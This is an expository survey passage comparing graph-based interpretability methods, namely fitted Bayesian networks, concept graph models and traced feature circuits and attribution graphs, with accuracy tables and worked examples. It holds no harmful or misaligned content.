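Le, Srivatsa and colleagues (2019), in *Using Graphical Models as Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, came closest to building in the kind of network that Harradon and colleagues fit afterwards. Their Deep Explainable Bayesian Networks join a deep network to a Bayesian network, which supplies the explanations. On image and text tasks, these models were about as accurate as models without explanations. The average accuracy of the explanations ranged from 68.3% to 84.8%, so building in a Bayesian network does not guarantee good explanations.

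### A classifier that learns its own graph

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, let a classifier learn which concepts to predict from which others. Despite the name, these models are unrelated to the Causal Concept Graphs fitted to GPT-2. A trained model handles a photograph in four steps:

1. A neural network computes two vectors for every concept, c⁺ for the concept being present and c⁻ for its being absent.
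2. For each concept at the top of the graph, the model predicts the probability v that the concept is present from these vectors.
3. It mixes the two vectors into one, v c⁺ + (1 − v) c⁻. If v is 0.8, the mixture is four-fifths c⁺.
4. It predicts every other concept from its parents' mixtures and its own two vectors, working down the graph to the answer.

The model has to learn the graph from the training data. During training, it keeps two copies of every concept and predicts each concept in one set from the other concepts in the second. A table holds the strength of every possible arrow. Its starting values come from conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one label remains once another is known and can differ between the two directions. Training adjusts the strengths along with the rest of the model, drops weak arrows and penalises cycles much as NOTEARS does.

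While learning to predict a concept, the model receives the true labels of the other concepts instead of its own predictions. This prepares it for users who set a concept by hand.

The finished graph shows how the classifier decides, not how the world works. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking. The model might predict well even though lung cancer does not cause smoking. The paper calls such a model causally transparent but not causally reliable. An engineer needs only transparency to explain a classifier, but a doctor deciding on a treatment also needs reliability.

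### Accuracy and corrections

Dominici and colleagues compared their model with a black box of equivalent capacity and with a basic concept bottleneck model. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over all the concepts and the final answer.

| Dataset | Black box | Concept bottleneck | Learned concept graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark (synthetic) | 90.15 | 90.34 | 88.24 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 99.53 | 99.55 | 99.44 |
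| CelebA (faces) | 79.55 | 79.00 | 78.23 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 94.85 | 92.17 | 93.32 |

The learned graph lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The paper gives a one-point loss as an example of a competitive result, and the model achieves this only on dSprites. The losses are still small for a classifier whose intermediate steps a person can inspect and correct.

The graph helps most when people correct concepts. On the face photographs, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the uncorrected concepts and answers by about 15 points. The models with separate concepts reached similar accuracy only after people had corrected every concept. The paper also reports a gain of up to about 25 points for the concepts alone, but the 25-point figure is doubtful because the scale of the accompanying plot ends near 10.

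The graph can also expose biases. In the face classifier, "wearing lipstick" depended directly on "attractive" and indirectly on "smiling". In a counterfactual example from the same paper, setting "wearing lipstick" also switches on "attractive", which seems to reverse the direct dependence. A graph without cycles can't contain both directions, so the two examples may come from different training runs.

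### Information that gets past the graph

A concept's vectors can contain information about more than that concept, a problem called leakage. The network computes the vectors from the whole photograph, so one of the numbers in the "dock" vectors could indicate whether the picture contains a bird. Any concept with "dock" as a parent would receive that number too. The graph would correctly show an arrow from "dock", but a user would wrongly conclude that the presence of a dock had influenced that concept. Leakage has been measured in a simpler design, Rountree and colleagues' bird classifier, where concepts labelled absent caused most of the change in the output.

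Dominici and colleagues represent concepts as vectors because single numbers can reduce accuracy when the labelled concepts don't cover everything the task requires. Vectors can carry the missing information, but this also makes leakage possible.

One of their experiments does not rule out leakage, although it may seem to. They held all of a concept's children fixed, changed the concept and measured how much of its effect on a later variable remained. None remained in their model, compared with about 98% in a concept bottleneck model for faces. Their model's result follows from its design, because changing a concept by hand only changes how the model mixes that concept's own vectors, and the mixture does not affect the fixed children. The vectors of the other concepts still come from the unaltered photograph. If those vectors contain information about a person's sex, fixing the node for sex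 will not remove that information from the decision.

The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues narrows this route by rounding each parent concept to 0 or 1 and predicting other concepts with logical rules, such as "C₃ is true if C₀ is true and C₁ is false". These rules show users how the parents determine a concept, whereas the learned concept graph shows only which parents matter. The model matched its competitors' concept accuracy on four image datasets, and corrections were far more effective than in models that predict concepts separately.

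However, a neural network chooses the rule for each input, using a vector computed from that input. Suppose the memory contains the two rules "C is true if A is true" and "C is true if A is false". Whatever the value of A, the network can make C true or false by choosing between them. Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per concept are enough to match a neural network's expressive power, whatever the set of concepts. If the concepts are irrelevant to the task, the information used to do it must come from the choice of rule.

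Both methods normally need concept labels, which have the drawbacks described earlier. CIFAR-10 has no concept labels, so the researchers obtained them from a vision-language model, and any of that model's mistakes carry over. Experts can also supply rules that relate concepts to each other. In one experiment, Debot and colleagues defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and these rules kept accuracy high when most of the labels were missing.

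A bigger obstacle for many users is that these methods cannot explain an existing classifier. Users would have to train and test a replacement, and explaining the replacement would not explain the old classifier's decisions. Dominici and colleagues reply that a surrogate, such as a fitted Bayesian network, can match a classifier's predictions without matching its structure, so it may not explain those decisions either.

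### Earlier graphs for image classifiers

Tracing starts from the existing classifier. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2020) uses a method halfway between tracing and a fitted Bayesian network. The method sorts each layer's activation patterns into clusters and estimates how often a cluster in one layer occurs together with a cluster in the next.

Clustering each layer as a whole gives a complete probability model of an ordinary layered network. The method was tested on a classifier with five layers of 1,000 neurons, using 40 clusters per layer. Each layer becomes one node with 40 possible values and a single parent, so the table between two layers has only 1,600 entries. Tables grow rapidly when nodes have many parents, and this design avoids that. But because each cluster describes a whole layer, the head and the outline of a body cannot be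 separate nodes.

In convolutional networks, every location in the picture gets its own cluster, which the authors call a visual word. One word might stand for a monkey's face and two words in a lower layer for its eye and part of its face. Exact calculation is no longer feasible because there are too many connections, so a program searches for the lower-layer words that best account for a word s. It scores each candidate t by

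(number of times t appears in the area that s covers) × log( P(t | s) / P(t) )

An eye that appears six times and is three times as common there as elsewhere scores 6 × log 3 ≈ 6.6. A background texture that appears 20 times but is only 10% more common there than elsewhere scores 20 × log 1.1 ≈ 1.9.

Konforti and colleagues applied this method to VGG-16 and ResNet50, two classifiers of everyday photographs. Because memory was limited, they modeled one class at a time, together with the classes the network confuses with it. The method requires no concept labels and doesn't alter the classifier. But its arrows come from counting how often words occur together, so two words may be connected only because both depend on something else, such as the lighting.

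Wang, Cui and colleagues, in *Interpreting Bottom-up Decision-Making of CNNs via Hierarchical Inference*, intervene on the classifier instead. Their method, CHAIN, explains a scene by objects, the objects by parts, and the parts by materials and colours. It randomly switches off units in one layer, records how a concept in the next modelled layer responds, and fits a linear formula to the results. It then translates the formula's weights into concepts of the earlier layer. The method requires many images with pixel-level labels, and the linear formula holds only for photographs close to the one it explains.

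### Measuring an arrow inside the model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trace the features of sparse autoencoders through a language model. Suppose the model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" or "are". The researchers choose a measure m of its preference, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They also choose a contrasting input, "The teachers". The effect of a feature a is then

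IE(a) = m("The teacher", with a set to its value for "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

This intervenes in the language model itself. Intervening on every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate all the effects from gradients. Harradon and colleagues objected that gradients describe only small changes. Marks and colleagues checked their estimates against real interventions and found them accurate except in the earliest parts of the model. They improved the estimates there by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values.

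For an arrow from an earlier feature u to a later feature d, the estimate is

(change in m per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (change in u)

If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 2, the arrow has an effect of 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. Some of u's influence on d may run through other features. If 0.2 of the 0.5 takes such a route, the program subtracts it, and the direct arrow has an effect of 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.18. The program keeps only the features and arrows with large effects.

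The autoencoders miss between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations. Marks and colleagues add the missing part to the graph as error nodes. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the model's behaviour the named features leave unexplained. In a fitted Bayesian network, the same lost information would distort the arrows without appearing anywhere in the network.

To test a graph, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains. A score of 1 means all of the preference remains, and 0 means no more remains than when every node is set to its average. On Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the preference. But the graph the researchers interpreted in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had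 86 nodes and scored 0.21, so a graph small enough to read may leave most of the model's behavior unexplained.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use these graphs to repair a classifier. They trained one on Pythia-70M's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one.

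The graph for the classifier's decisions contained 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted language associated with women. They switched these 55 off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often its answers matched the profession, how often they matched the gender (50% would be chance), and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

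| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without any extra labelled biographies. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph, because the features' names led to correct predictions about new biographies. However, the authors had built the bias into the data and knew what kind of feature to look for, so an engineer facing an unknown bias would have a harder task.

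### Attribution graphs for larger models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of feature. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The researchers at Anthropic trained a transcoder, a network that imitates what the MLPs compute using only a few active features at a time. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

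The replacement is imperfect. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token in only 50% of test cases, though the test left out tokens that the original found easy. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the original's outputs for that prompt. An arrow from feature s to feature t then has the strength

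A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w adds up the direct routes from s to t. If s has an activation of 3 and w is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the input of t. Adding all the contributions gives that input exactly, so no influence is counted twice.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for the word's first letter, which in turn promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by directing the model's attention, which the graph can't show because the method holds attention fixed.

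Matching outputs on one prompt does not prove that the original model works in the same way. To check this, researchers changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those expected from the graph. The results generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations. The graphs are also hard to read. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

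Researchers have nevertheless used the method on much larger models than anyone has explained with a fitted Bayesian network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using transcoders with up to 30 million features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for applying the method to models with published weights.

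Later work extends the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes both pictures and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] at once. Given the same prompts, the modified model produces pictures that are qualitatively the same as the original's but not identical. Graph size is still a constraint, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considers only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

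Learned features may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B accounted almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs. Restoring only those neurons was enough to preserve the choice, which was lost when only they were removed. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLPs, which mix many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the graphs about 100 times smaller.

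This weakens the argument that neurons are unsuitable as nodes, but it doesn't mean that every neuron is interpretable. *ADAG* (2026) starts from the same neuron graphs, groups the neurons automatically and generates a description of each group. These descriptions need testing for the same reasons as other feature names.

### What a traced graph cannot answer

The arrows in feature circuits and attribution graphs measure effects on one input or average effects over a set of inputs. They don't define a joint probability distribution. Suppose a user knows only that a photograph was classified as "no pedestrian" and that the outline feature was on. The user can calculate how likely it is that the head feature was off from a Bayesian network, but not from a traced graph, because a traced graph doesn't record how often combinations of features occur. A traced graph also can't be used to find the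 most probable explanation or flag an improbable combination.

Running many inputs and counting the combinations would supply the missing frequencies, but that is the same work as filling in a Bayesian network's tables. The two methods could be combined by using traced effects to choose which few parents each feature keeps. If 86 yes-or-no features had three parents each, their tables would need only 1,376 entries. Someone would still have to test the resulting probabilities against the model.

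| | Fitted Bayesian network | Built-in concepts | Traced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the graph show what the model computes? | Only approximately, and rarely tested | Yes between concepts, but vectors can carry other information | Approximately, from effects measured in the model, with attention or errors partly unexplained |
| Concept labels needed? | No | Yes, or labels from another model | Usually not, though CHAIN needs them |
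| Accuracy lost | None if the original stays in use | 0.1 to 1.9 points with a learned graph | None if the original stays in use |
| Size handled | VGG16 | Classifiers of faces and small photographs | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

For an image classifier already in use, tracing is better for finding out why one photograph got its label, because an engineer can change a feature in the classifier and check the result. A fitted Bayesian network is better for questions about many photographs, such as whether darker winter pictures explain a fall in detections. The network's arrows also need to be checked by changing features in the classifier before anyone relies on its do() probabilities.

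Built-in concepts suit regulated decisions based on tabular data, such as credit scoring. Columns like income and age already have names, so labelling takes little work, and the lender may be able to train a new model. Dominici and colleagues suggest proving that one variable cannot affect another by checking that no path of arrows connects them. A regulator might want such a proof for a protected characteristic. The proof would be worthless if the model also used vectors computed from the whole application, so the lender should leave them out, even if this makes the model less accurate. The lender would also have to check whether other columns, such as postcode, reveal the characteristic. With few enough columns, an ordinary Bayesian network could itself be the classifier. Dominici and colleagues used three image datasets and a small synthetic one, so their accuracy figures may not carry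 over to credit data.

Of the three methods, only tracing has produced results at the scale of a large language model. Nobody can list and label in advance all the concepts a general model uses, and probability tables for thousands of features would be impossible to fill. An engineer can trace the model's computation on a single prompt, then test the most important arrows in the resulting graph by changing the features they connect in the original model.
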